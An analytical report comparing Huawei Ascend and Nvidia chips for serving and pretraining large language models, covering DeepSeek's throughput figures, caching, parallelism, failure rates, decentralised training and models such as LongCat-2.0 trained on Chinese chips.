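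With eight users per chip, the Ascend nearly matches the B200's throughput. Both chips run far below their arithmetic and bandwidth limits at that load, probably because fixed delays, such as passing messages and starting each operation, take up most of the time. With 256 users, the Ascend reaches only 36% of the B200's throughput. TMTPost attributes the widening gap mainly to memory. But the Ascend has 50% of the B200's memory bandwidth, so bandwidth alone can't explain the gap, and the Ascend's weaker arithmetic probably begins to matter too.

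However, near-parity at eight users isn't worth much to an operator with more customers waiting. A B200 could take on about 25 users before it slowed to the speed at which an Ascend serves eight. If the operator fills each chip until its users get the same speed, the ratio hardly changes with load and stays between 3.1 and 3.4. (There is no value for the last two rows because the B200 with 256 users, the most in the charts, is still faster for each user than the Ascend with 128.)

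This also explains why TecnoAndroid's figure in the previous section gives an Ascend only about 30% of a GB200's decode throughput, even though it has half the bandwidth. The figure compares the two chips at the same speed per user, 212 tokens a second, where the charts show almost the same result.

In DeepSeek's live service, users on the Blackwell chip got 239 tokens a second and users on the Ascend got 138. On the charts, those speeds correspond to roughly 90 users per B200 and 60 per Ascend, which means a B200 decodes about 2.5 times as many tokens per second as an Ascend. Press reports put the ratio at 2.4, and the two figures need not match exactly because the charts use longer inputs than live traffic. DeepSeek would need about 3.3 Ascends per B200 to give its Ascend users 239 tokens a second as well. It charges the same price for faster output, so the headline ratio of 2.7 leaves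 out part of the Blackwell chip's advantage.

Freedom Bunker and TecnoAndroid both present the new figures as better than a rule of thumb they attribute to DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, that one Blackwell is worth four Ascends. The improvement is smaller than it looks when the chips are compared at equal speed. It may not be an improvement on his estimate at all, because in Naslovi.net's version he was talking about training a very large model, and serving figures can't show that a training estimate was too pessimistic.

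Comparing chips at equal numbers of users or at equal speed also gives different results for Nvidia's H20. In the earlier calculation for Llama 3 70B, which left out the cache, the H20 matched the H100's speed at about 44 users. But the H100 could serve 295 users at that speed, as many as 6.7 H20s. The H20's reputation as a strong inference chip is therefore much better deserved for a service with long caches or few simultaneous users than for a busy service with short caches. The H20 has the same bandwidth as the Ascend 950DT but only about a third of its 8-bit arithmetic throughput, so it will probably fall behind the Ascend as batches grow.

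### Why caching helps a chip with weak prefill

The average request had 98,000 input tokens, but according to DeepSeek, 97.2% of input tokens came from the cache, which leaves about 2,700 new tokens per request. DeepSeek stores the KV cache from earlier requests, and when a new request repeats the same text, the chips can load the cache instead of recomputing it. These long inputs were therefore an easier test for a chip that is weak at prefill than their length suggests.

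At TecnoAndroid's prefill speeds, one Ascend would process 2,700 tokens in about 105 milliseconds and one Blackwell chip in about 35. That 70-millisecond difference nearly matches the 72-millisecond gap in time to first token, though this could be partly a coincidence, since real requests also queue and run on several chips at once. Without the cache, the same request would take one Ascend 3.8 seconds and one Blackwell 1.3 seconds.

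Hit rates this high probably come from long conversations and AI agents, which resend their whole history with each request. A service whose users each upload a new document would get far fewer hits. Even a fall from 97.2% to 90% would multiply the prefill work by 3.6, and the Ascend's weakness at prefill would then matter much more.

The model's design also keeps its cache small. NDTV Profit reports that V4.1 Flash stores 890 bytes per token, down from 3,514 in the previous Flash model. A conversation of 98,000 tokens takes about 87 MB, and DeepSeek keeps some parts of the cache for three to seven days, according to TMTPost.

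Another operator who installs DeepInfer on the same Ascends would have to build the code that manages the cache and balances the load before expecting similar revenue. ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer* reports that DeepSeek held this code back from the first release in October because it is closely tied to the company's internal systems. TecnoAndroid lists the cache manager as still missing in December.

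### Links between dozens of chips

V4.1 Flash also needs fast links between chips, because DeepSeek divides the model's experts among them, an arrangement called expert parallelism. The chips send each token to the ones that hold its experts. The benchmark model has 384 experts that tokens can be sent to. If eight chips share them, each chip holds 48 and may have to read all 48 from memory at every step. With 64 chips, each holds six and reads an eighth as much. Each expert also handles tokens from the users of 64 chips instead of eight, so the chip does more arithmetic for every byte it reads.

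Wider sharing is worth the extra communication for a chip that is short of memory bandwidth, as long as the links between chips can carry the traffic. TMTPost reports that 64-way sharing gave higher throughput than 8-way sharing at every point in DeepSeek's tests. According to DeepSeek's documentation, the benefit ends once memory bandwidth is no longer the bottleneck, and wider sharing then only adds communication and waiting.

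The Ascend's progress gives some idea of how much the links between chips matter. DeepSeek went from spreading experts over 32 chips to spreading them over 64, on new Huawei nodes that connect 128 chips optically. TecnoAndroid reports that decode throughput per chip rose from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens a second, while the time per token fell slightly, from 5.0 to 4.7 milliseconds. At the older throughput, it would take about nine Ascends to match one B200's current performance. DeepSeek and Huawei also improved their software over the same period, so the gain isn't all due to the links.

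For a small operator, the number of chips needed may be a bigger obstacle than their speed. ServerNews reports that DeepInfer's smallest efficient setup uses 128 GPUs, 64 for prefill and 64 for decode. Smaller groups can run the model, but less efficiently.

Zuo and colleagues had earlier tested CloudMatrix-Infer, serving software for Huawei's system of 384 linked Ascend 910Cs, with DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. They reported 6,688 tokens a second per chip in prefill and 1,943 in decode, with a limit of 50 milliseconds per output token. With a 15-millisecond limit, decode fell to 538. These are the developers' own results. Multiplying decode throughput by the time per token gives about 97 simultaneous users per chip under the looser limit and eight under the tighter one. Each dollar of a 910C's hourly cost to its operator adds at least $0.14 to the cost of a million output tokens under the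 looser limit and $0.52 under the tighter one.

The 950DT generates 8,400 tokens a second with 64 users, at less than 8 milliseconds per token. Most of this large gain must come from a less demanding model and from better software and links, because the chip's bandwidth is only 25% higher than the 910C's and its peak 16-bit arithmetic rate is lower. Throughput figures for different models therefore can't be used to compare chips.

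Nvidia's results suggest that large linked systems matter less without a tight latency limit. Nvidia's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能* lists scores from MLPerf, an industry benchmark to which companies submit their own results. On DeepSeek-R1, a server with eight B200s produced 58,582 tokens a second, or about 7,300 per chip, while a rack with 72 GB200s produced 486,141, or about 6,750 per chip. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the rack produced only 5% more per chip than the server. The table gives accuracy targets but no latency limits, and different companies tuned some of the systems, so differences of a few per cent mean little. Still, a company that processes documents overnight may do about as well with ordinary servers, while one whose users need fast responses has more reason to pay for a rack.

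About four 910Cs would replace one B200 on R1, judging by the ratio of Nvidia's 7,300 to CloudMatrix-Infer's 1,943. This estimate is rough at best, because the MLPerf chips handled prefill as well as decode, and the tests had different inputs, latency limits and software.

### Software changes the ratio

SemiAnalysis's InferenceX team repeats its measurements as software changes. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) describe its tests of DeepSeek V4 over the first 43 days after release, when performance on the same model improved significantly. A single measurement can therefore misrank a chip if its software is newer or older than its rival's. Nvidia's chips also keep improving through software. In October, ServerNews reported revenue of $38 per GPU-hour for DeepSeek's service, when the company had published tests only on Nvidia hardware. By December, revenue had risen by a quarter to $47.50 per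 GPU-hour at off-peak prices, although changes in traffic could account for some of the increase.

Comparisons of results from different tests are especially weak. udn's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* reports a Chinese outlet's conclusion that the Ascend 950DT performs slightly better than Nvidia's H200 at inference. The outlet compared DeepSeek's figures with public test data, including Nvidia's technical blogs. The H200 has more bandwidth than the 950DT and about twice its 8-bit arithmetic throughput, so a lead for the 950DT more likely comes from DeepSeek's tuning and caching than from the chip.

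The older claim that a 910C has 60% of an H100's inference performance has a similar problem. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% Nvidia H100 inference performance* gives no model, input length or latency limit for it. The ratio is hard to use without these, because the 950DT's ratio changes so much with the number of users.

### Older chips still in service

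Current models do run on old hardware. Alauda, a company that sells software for running AI models, tested DeepSeek's V4-Flash on eight Ascend 910B4 chips with only 32 GB of memory each. The 910B4 is a version of the 910B, the predecessor of the 910C. Alauda's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W4A8)* reports that compressing the weights to 4 bits reduces them to about 151 GB, spread over all eight chips. *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, a guide from the widely used open-source serving project vLLM, describes an 8-bit version running on one server with eight 64 GB Ascends. NVIDIA lists the H100, a four-year-old design, as the test hardware for the July 2026 version of V4-Flash.

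All of this evidence comes from vendor or project documentation, which shows that the models fit and run, but not that they run cheaply. The best software may also not support older chips. ServerNews notes that DeepInfer supports no Nvidia chips older than Blackwell, which excludes the H100, the H20 and the A100. Owners of those chips need other serving software, such as vLLM.

A server with eight 80 GB A100s would have enough memory even for V4.1 Flash. The model's weights take up about 552 GB at 8 bits, and the server has 640 GB. The remaining 88 GB would hold around 1,000 conversations of 98,000 tokens, ignoring working memory. But the software would have to convert the weights to 16 bits for the arithmetic, and DeepSeek uses 64 chips for decode, far more than the eight in this server.

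If software uses both chips equally well, the specifications imply that an A100 must cost less than 61% as much per hour as an H100 to produce cheaper tokens in bandwidth-limited decode, and less than 32% as much in prefill. Even chips that are already paid for may not be worth running in a data centre that has no spare power, because a newer chip would produce more tokens with the same electricity.

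### Why revenue per chip is not profit

DeepSeek calculated its revenue per chip by applying its off-peak prices to the tokens it served during two busy hours. It charges more at peak times, so it may have earned more than 118 yuan per chip in those hours. But the chips cost money all day and earn less when traffic is low. DeepSeek did not disclose what it paid for the chips, electricity or maintenance, so outsiders cannot work out its profit on either chip.

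Chip prices could change the comparison a good deal, since the Ascend earns only 37% as much as the Blackwell but also costs less. Freedom Bunker relays one commentator's guess of $37,500 for an Ascend 950DT and $50,000 for a Blackwell. At those prices, the Blackwell earns twice as much per dollar of purchase price. Epoch AI assumed $20,000 for the Ascend and $40,000 for the Blackwell (a B300 rather than a B200), which would reduce the Blackwell's lead to about 35%.

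Deutsche Bank analyst Tenny Song estimates that DeepSeek's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service, is about 80% when V4.1 Flash runs on Huawei's 950DT, according to udn's *陸國產算力帶動 德銀估：DeepSeek在華為昇騰上毛利率達80%*. The bank estimates about 30% for two other Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax. Song warns that DeepSeek probably pays Huawei less than its competitors do and treats 80% as an upper benchmark. The purchase price is undisclosed, so the estimate can't be much more reliable than guesses about that price.

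DeepSeek's purchasing plans are some evidence that it finds the Ascend 950DT good enough for serving. It plans to install at least 160,000 of them in Inner Mongolia for inference and doesn't currently intend to train on them, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in udn's *DeepSeek傳採購16萬顆華為昇騰950DT 劍指AI推理算力*. At 2.7 Ascends per Blackwell, they would earn as much as about 59,000 Blackwells. But DeepSeek can't freely buy Blackwells, so the order doesn't show that it prefers the Ascend at current prices. Delivery of all the chips may take more than a year because Huawei is short of production capacity and high-end memory.

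## Why is large-scale pretraining harder to move to weaker chips?

By their specifications, the 160,000 Ascend 950DTs that DeepSeek plans to install for inference can do as much 16-bit arithmetic as 69,000 to 88,000 H100s, enough for a very large pretraining run. But that capacity is usable for pretraining only if the chips can work together on a single job for months, which gets harder as their number grows.

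### Four ways to split the work

*Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) counts 16 bytes of memory per parameter during training, for the weights, gradients and optimiser state. The 535-billion-parameter model it describes therefore needs about 8.6 TB, more than 43 B200s can hold. Developers also want far more chips than this minimum, to train faster. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) identifies four ways to divide a training run among chips, each of which creates different traffic between them.

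Data parallelism divides the text among copies of the model, which combine their gradients once per step. In a sharded version, each chip stores only a slice of the weights and fetches the rest of each layer shortly before using it. This increases traffic by half, but the chips can fetch one layer while they compute another.

Tensor parallelism splits each large matrix across several chips. Each chip multiplies its own part, and the chips then combine their intermediate results, or activations. They do this in every layer, and How To Scale Your Model points out that the computation has to wait for it. Developers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism inside one server, where the links are fastest.

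Pipeline parallelism puts consecutive layers on different chips. Each chip only has to send activations to the next, so slower links are enough. However, the later chips sit idle until the earlier ones send them activations. To reduce this idle time, engineers split the batch into small portions and keep several in the pipeline at once, which works only if each pipeline gets enough text.

Expert parallelism makes chips exchange tokens in every mixture-of-experts layer. DeepSeek also uses it in serving, but training requires the exchange in the backward pass as well as the forward pass. In training DeepSeek-V3, this communication took about as long as the computation, according to DeepSeek figures cited in UW PLSE's *Parallelism in ML Training* (2026). NVIDIA says small delays add up across layers until adding GPUs no longer increases throughput, though it has an interest in stressing the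 problem because it sells racks of 72 tightly linked GPUs as the remedy. But even on a cluster of such racks, Wojdyla's 535-billion-parameter run achieved only 21.5% of the chips' peak.

Large runs combine several of these methods and send the heaviest traffic over the fastest links. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s using tensor, pipeline and data parallelism, plus a further method for splitting long texts. DeepSeek still trained V3 with slower links within each server, but it had to leave out tensor parallelism and limit how many servers each token could be sent to.

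### More chips for the same batch

Let N be the number of parameters, B the tokens in a batch, n the number of chips, P the peak FLOP/s of each chip and u its utilisation. The forward and backward passes together take about six operations per parameter per token, so

compute time per step = 6 × N × B / (n × P × u)

To pool the gradients, each participant has to receive about two numbers per parameter, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show. The participant can be a whole server if its chips first add up their gradients over the internal links. If a number takes two bytes and W is the rate at which the server receives data, then

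exchange time per step = 4 × N / W

The number of chips appears only in the first formula, so doubling it halves the work per chip and the compute time but doesn't change the exchange time.

The table applies this to Llama 3 70B with a batch of 16 million tokens, as in How To Scale Your Model's example. It assumes 40% utilisation and servers of eight H100s, each server receiving 400 GB a second from the network. The last column assumes that the chips never calculate and communicate at the same time.

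| H100s | Tokens per chip | Compute time | Exchange time | Share of time spent communicating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 15,600 | 16.6 s | 0.7 s | 4% |
| 4,096 | 3,900 | 4.2 s | 0.7 s | 14% |
| 16,384 | 980 | 1.0 s | 0.7 s | 40% |

A larger batch would give each chip more work, but this helps only up to a point. As the batch grows, the gradients become almost free of noise, and the model learns little from more text in the same step.

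Engineers can hide the exchange behind the backward pass as long as the exchange is the shorter of the two. From the formulas above, that requires

n × P × u ≤ B × W

In the example, the limit is 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The left side is the cluster's total arithmetic rate, so the limit is the same whether the cluster has 16,200 H100s or 108,000 H20s. Each H20 does less work than an H100 but does it more slowly, so the share of time spent communicating stays the same if each server has the same network connection.

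That requires 6.7 times as many connections. But the share of time spent communicating rises if the substitute chips have slower links or the developer spends less on the network. At 200 GB a second per server, a cluster with the arithmetic capacity of 4,096 H100s would spend 25% of its time communicating instead of 14%. The slower links of the A800 and H800 therefore directly handicapped training.

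### A run of 10^26 FLOP

To finish a pretraining run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days (7.8 million seconds), a cluster has to sustain 1.29 × 10^19 FLOP/s. An H100 at 40% utilisation sustains 396 trillion FLOP/s, so the run needs about 32,500 of them. At the same utilisation, it needs about 217,000 H20s. The Ascend 910C has a peak of 752 trillion FLOP/s, and at 30% utilisation the run needs about 57,000 of them.

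These utilisations are assumptions. The 910C's is lower because its software is less mature, but nobody outside Huawei and its customers can say how much lower it should be. At 20% utilisation the run would take 85,500 chips, and at 40% it would take 43,000. Judging by Wojdyla's 21.5%, even 40% on Nvidia chips is probably optimistic for a mixture-of-experts model.

With the batch and network above, data parallelism alone could use only half the computing power the run needs, so the developer also has to split the model across chips. If the batch consists of 2,000 texts of 8,000 tokens each, there are 16 H100s, or two servers, per text. With H20s there are 108 chips, or about 14 servers, per text, so more of the traffic has to travel over the slower links between servers. Pipeline parallelism would keep that traffic small, but one text provides little work to fill a long pipeline.

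The 910C avoids most of this problem because there are about 28 chips per text, far fewer than the 384 that share one fast network.

### Failures multiply with the number of chips

If chips fail independently, a cluster's average time between failures is one chip's average divided by the number of chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) uses this formula to simulate very large clusters.

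Meta's Llama 3 405B run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to Avraham and colleagues, or about one every three hours. Most were due to GPU or memory faults. With 16,384 chips, that is one interruption per chip every 5.8 years. The next table applies this rate to the 10^26 FLOP run, assuming each interruption takes ten minutes, including lost work.

| Chip | Number | Average time between failures | Share of time left for training |
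|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 32,500 | 94 minutes | 90% |
| Ascend 910C | 57,000 | 53 minutes | 84% |
| H20 | 217,000 | 14 minutes | 58% |

The H20 developer would have to add chips to make up for the lost time, and the added chips would cause more failures. The table probably overstates how well the 910C would do, because McGuire reports that it is less reliable. If each chip failed once a year, the rate that Douillard and colleagues assume, the Ascend cluster would fail every nine minutes and spend less than half its time training.

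How fast the cluster recovers matters as much as how often it fails. Douillard and colleagues simulate a cluster of 150,000 chips, assuming that it can reconfigure itself in tens of seconds. The cluster does useful work 72% of the time if it stops completely for every failure, and 88% if it can carry on with the remaining chips. Much of the penalty for using many weak chips therefore depends on engineering that the developer can improve.

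### Errors that stay in the model

Immature software also disrupts training more than serving. A bug that stops a synchronised training run idles every chip in it, so a day-long stoppage of the 57,000 Ascends would lose 1.4 million chip-hours. A crash in serving takes down one copy of the model. Engineers can also refine serving software on a small group of chips before installing it on the rest, whereas some training faults appear only in very large clusters.

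Faults that don't stop the run can be worse. *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, a blog post that relays a conversation with an unnamed person, has a second-hand story about GPT-4. OpenAI supposedly added up gradients in a 16-bit format that is too coarse for large sums, which set back the early training. In that format, adding 1 ten thousand times gives 2,048, because there is no way to write 2,049 and the chip rounds it down every time. (The post puts the sticking point at 1,024, but the format can still represent every whole number up to 2,048.)

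The story is hearsay, but the arithmetic is right, and it shows why a consistent error does more harm than a random one. Random errors partly cancel out over many steps, while an error that always goes in the same direction accumulates in the weights, and every later step builds on it. If the developer discovers the error after a month, the run may have to restart from a copy of the model saved before the fault, losing a month of work, or 41 million chip-hours on the Ascend cluster.

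An operator who finds a numerical fault in serving software can fix it and carry on, because the fault never changed the weights. Such faults are also easier to find in serving than in training, because the operator can run the same model on an Nvidia chip and compare the answers. A developer training a new model on an unfamiliar chip has no finished model to use for comparison.

### How large can a synchronised run get?

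Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated how far H100 clusters could scale in a three-month run. On their baseline assumptions, above about 10^28 FLOP, moving data begins to reduce utilisation significantly. The best available links between servers could raise this threshold to about 10^30 FLOP. Beyond about 10^31 FLOP, the run can't finish in three months however many chips the developer has. This is because training steps, and the layers within them, must run in sequence, and every message takes some minimum time. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives slightly higher limits of 2 × 10^28 and 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

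These limits are theoretical, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect real runs to fall short of them. Larger batches or wider, shallower models could raise them. Chips with slower links would reach the first limit sooner.

Even so, trouble begins at 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the size of the 10^26 FLOP run. Training at that scale in 90 days would take over 3 million H100s or 22 million H20s, so a developer with weak chips would probably run out of chips, money or electricity before reaching it. At 10^26 FLOP, the obstacles are the cost of a larger network, more frequent failures and poor software, all of which a determined developer can reduce.

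### Training over slow links

All of this assumes that every chip takes part in every step. Developers have already spread such runs across distant sites. NVIDIA trained its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 model on a total of 3,072 GPUs in two data centres about 1,000 km apart, and reports over 96% of the throughput of a single site. *multicluster training*, a set of research notes, quotes Google's Thomas Kurian saying the company trained Gemini across multiple sites. But in each case, one company owns the sites and can pay for fast connections between them.

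DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, needs much less communication between sites. Each site trains its own full copy of the model alone for H steps, then calculates how much its weights have changed since the last exchange. The sites average these changes, a second optimiser applies the average to the shared weights, and all the sites continue from there. Exchanging once every H steps instead of every step cuts the traffic by a factor of H. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the original experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance.

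The sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the same amount of computation can produce a worse model. Estimates of how much worse differ. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) found that DiLoCo can match or even beat ordinary data parallelism with less than a hundredth of the communication. Epoch AI, using the paper's tables, calculates that going from one site to eight is like dividing the training compute by 1.5, and that 10,000 sites might need six times as much compute as a central cluster. These findings can both be true, since Epoch AI seems to compare DiLoCo at eight sites with DiLoCo at one, which is a stronger baseline than ordinary training.

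Douillard and colleagues went further and let the sites run at their own pace, so that one failure no longer stops the others. With eight groups of chips, their models scored about as well as ordinarily trained ones at up to 9 billion parameters. They also trained a small model on two generations of Google's TPU chips at once, with the slowest group 18% behind the fastest. When the groups waited for one another, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. Without waiting, they were always busy, and the model's text scores were no lower. This is encouraging for owners of older chips, though the gap between an H20 and an H100 is much larger.

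The largest of these experiments used about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that most comparisons measure only how well the model predicts text, not how well it performs tasks after fine-tuning.

### The largest decentralised runs

Several groups have pretrained models over ordinary internet connections. The compute figures below are six times parameters times tokens.

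| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Hardware | A 10^26 FLOP run is larger by | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | up to 112 H100s | 1,700 times | Lidin and colleagues |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | – | 350 times | Lidin and colleagues |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | up to 20 participants, each with at least eight B200s | 210 times | Lidin and colleagues |
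| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 nodes, mostly consumer GPUs | 3,900 times | Avraham and colleagues |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of the four. Participants exchanged updates every 30 steps. They sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values and stored each in two bits, which made an update over 146 times smaller. Each exchange took 70 seconds after 20 minutes of computing, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, and was somewhat weaker on several other tests. But Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the two models were trained on different data, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the slow links affected the model's quality.

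In a press release, 0G Labs (2026) disputes Covenant's record by pointing to a model with 107 billion parameters that it trained in July 2025. *DiLoCoX* (2025), the paper behind that model, reports pretraining a model of that size over a network of 1 gigabit per second. But the company is comparing parameter counts, and a larger model can take less compute to train than a smaller one if it learns from much less text. 0G Labs has since begun to train the model again in public.

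Covenant-72B is good evidence that training can tolerate slow links, but it used some of the strongest chips available, and the eight in each server had fast links to one another. Pluralis-8B is a more direct test of weak chips. Avraham and colleagues divided the model into seven stages so that a consumer GPU had to hold only one, and compressed the traffic between stages about a hundredfold. Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times during the 40-day run. With the same computing power, the system processed 63% as many tokens as a central H100 cluster, so it would need about 1.6 times the computing power to train at the same speed. That is a modest penalty for such poor conditions, but the model was very small.

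Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth as much compute as frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B used only 1.7 times as much as Consilience, which barely narrows the gap. The compute used in decentralised runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier training, but Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up this decade. It expects gathering enough chips to be a bigger problem than slow connections.

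A company with weak chips in its own data centres doesn't need volunteers and can afford much better connections than they have. It could divide the 217,000 H20s into eight groups of about 27,000 and let each train at its own pace. Each group would then have a failure about every 112 minutes, less often than the single cluster of 32,500 H100s. If Epoch AI's factor of 1.5 applies, the company would need about 326,000 H20s to finish in 90 days, or 135 days with the original 217,000. Each group would still need fast internal links, and the method would have to work at 210 times the compute of Covenant-72B.

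## Which models have been trained on substitute chips?

On 30 June 2026, the Chinese delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model that it says it trained entirely on Chinese chips. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) describes it as the largest model yet to complete full training on such chips. Less than two weeks earlier, Shen (2026) had written in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that no top Chinese model was known to have been pretrained on homegrown chips.

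If Meituan's account is true, a developer can pretrain a very large model on substitute chips. But Meituan's few published figures suggest that each chip did far less useful work per day than the capped Nvidia chips DeepSeek used in 2024.

### DeepSeek-V3 on capped Nvidia chips

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-known model trained on a substitute chip. It has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), a think-tank paper, gives DeepSeek's figures for the training: 2,788,000 hours on Nvidia H800s, or $5.576 million at $2 an hour. At six operations per parameter per token, that is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 33% of the chips' 16-bit peak. (DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high, so the share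 of that peak would be about 17%.)

The $5.6 million covers only the final training, not earlier experiments or hardware purchases. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company had spent $1.63 billion on servers alone.

DeepSeek might also have used better chips than it admitted. CSIS points out that it would have had a reason to hide any H100s it owned, because the chip has never been legal to sell in China. Anonymous sources told SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had at least 10,000 of them. But the analyst Ben Thompson observes that many of V3's design choices make sense only for chips with slow links, such as the H800. That is good evidence that DeepSeek had many H800s and designed the model for them, though it doesn't rule out some H100s elsewhere in the company.

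V3 shows that a skilled team can work around slow links between chips, but it provides little evidence about chips with low arithmetic throughput or immature software.

### Early runs on Huawei's chips

Chinese developers were pretraining models on Ascend chips before the export controls began. *CodeGeeX* (2023) describes a 13-billion-parameter model for writing computer code, trained in 2022 on 1,536 Ascend 910s. The run processed 850 billion tokens in two months, using about 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP. At the chip's peak of 256 trillion FLOP/s, the cluster could have done roughly 30 times as much computation in that time. Some of the shortfall must have come from stoppages and tuning, since the team was still improving MindSpore, Huawei's software framework for training, during the run.

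Three years later Huawei reported much better utilisation, 30% of peak, when it trained the 718-billion-parameter *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) on about 6,000 Ascends. Its engineers had first simulated many model designs and picked one that suited the chip. They used many small experts, for example, and chose multi-head latent attention partly because its balance of arithmetic and memory traffic suits the Ascend. Few customers could match this, because Huawei designs the chip, writes its software and can shape the model to fit both.

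The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips but never completed a successful run, even with a team of Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference. The article relies on unnamed sources, who blamed unstable chips, slow links between chips and weak software. If they were right, Huawei could train a model of DeepSeek's size on Ascends, but one of China's most capable developers could not.

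Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, argued that weaker chips make training cheaper. Its technical report *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes Ling-Plus, a model with 290 billion parameters, of which 28.8 billion are active for each token. Ant put the cost of training on a trillion tokens at 6.35 million yuan with high-performance chips and 5.08 million yuan with lower-specification ones, a saving of 20%. Ant didn't name the chips, but Bloomberg reported that they included some from Alibaba and Huawei.

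The 20% saving depends on the assumed price of the strong chips. At DeepSeek's price of $2 an hour per chip, training V3 on a trillion tokens cost about $0.4 million. Ant's cheaper option comes to about $0.7 million for the same number of tokens, for a model with fewer active parameters. The two companies used different rental prices, so this doesn't prove that Ant's chips were worse value, but the saving might not be 20% at DeepSeek's prices.

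### LongCat-2.0

LongCat-2.0 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 48 billion parameters for each token. Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, reports that pretraining covered more than 35 trillion tokens without rollbacks, so the engineers never had to return to an earlier saved copy of the model because training had gone wrong. Chips must still have failed often, since a cluster of 50,000 chips would stop about once an hour at the rate of interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run.

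The figure of 50,000 comes from a company statement quoted in The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. Meituan did not name the chip's maker. Many people believe the chip was Huawei's Ascend 910C, but xyzlabs's *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* traces that belief to guesses based on details such as 64 GB of memory per die. The guess is reasonable, since the 910C has two dies and 128 GB of memory, but neither company has confirmed it.

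Meituan also called LongCat-2.0 the first trillion-parameter model to be both trained and run on a domestic cluster of this size. The claim may be true only because it specifies the cluster's size, since China Telecom had already extended its TeleChat series, which it develops on Ascend chips, to more than a trillion parameters.

When the model came out, The Decoder noted that nobody could yet download it, which made Meituan's claims hard to check. Meituan has since published the weights, so outsiders can test the model. By Meituan's measurements, it scores 59.5% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, against 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 69.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. But outsiders can't tell from the weights which chips were used for training, so the only evidence for the hardware claim is still Meituan's own statement.

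The model card does not give utilisation, but we can estimate a ceiling on how much useful arithmetic each accelerator did per day. Training 48 billion active parameters on 35 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 FLOP, three times as much as DeepSeek-V3 took. Meituan says pretraining took "millions of accelerator-days". If that means at least two million, Meituan used at least 17 times as many chip-days as V3, which took 2.8 million H800-hours, or 116,000 days. Each of Meituan's accelerators would then have done at most about 18% as much useful arithmetic per day as each H800.

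If the accelerators were 910Cs, they ran at less than 8% of their peak, or less than 16% if Meituan counted each of the chip's two dies as an accelerator. This is weak evidence of the exact efficiency, because the phrase is imprecise and Meituan may have included experiments, idle time or restarts. Even so, these figures are hard to reconcile with the 30% that Huawei reported for Pangu. At 30%, 50,000 of these chips could do 10^25 FLOP in ten days, while two million accelerator-days would take the same cluster 40 days.

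The difference would matter a great deal in a larger run. By the previous section's estimate, 57,000 Ascend 910Cs at 30% utilisation could do 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. At the highest rate consistent with Meituan's figures, 50,000 accelerators would need more than a year to do the same.

### Tuning models for the Ascend 910C

Two projects have published more detail about the 910C. In June 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) cited a social media post by the Shenzhen government reporting that a team had post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on at least 1,000 910Cs. The team included Huawei, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute and two other research institutions in the city. A month later the Loop Area Institute published *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which appears to describe the same project.

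DeepSeek had already trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter model. The team continued pretraining it on new text and fine-tuned it for operations research, which includes problems such as scheduling and routing. The model's average score on four tests in that field rose from 70.2% to 77.3%. Because the team updated every parameter, it faced many of the engineering problems of pretraining, but the job was far smaller and started from a model that already worked.

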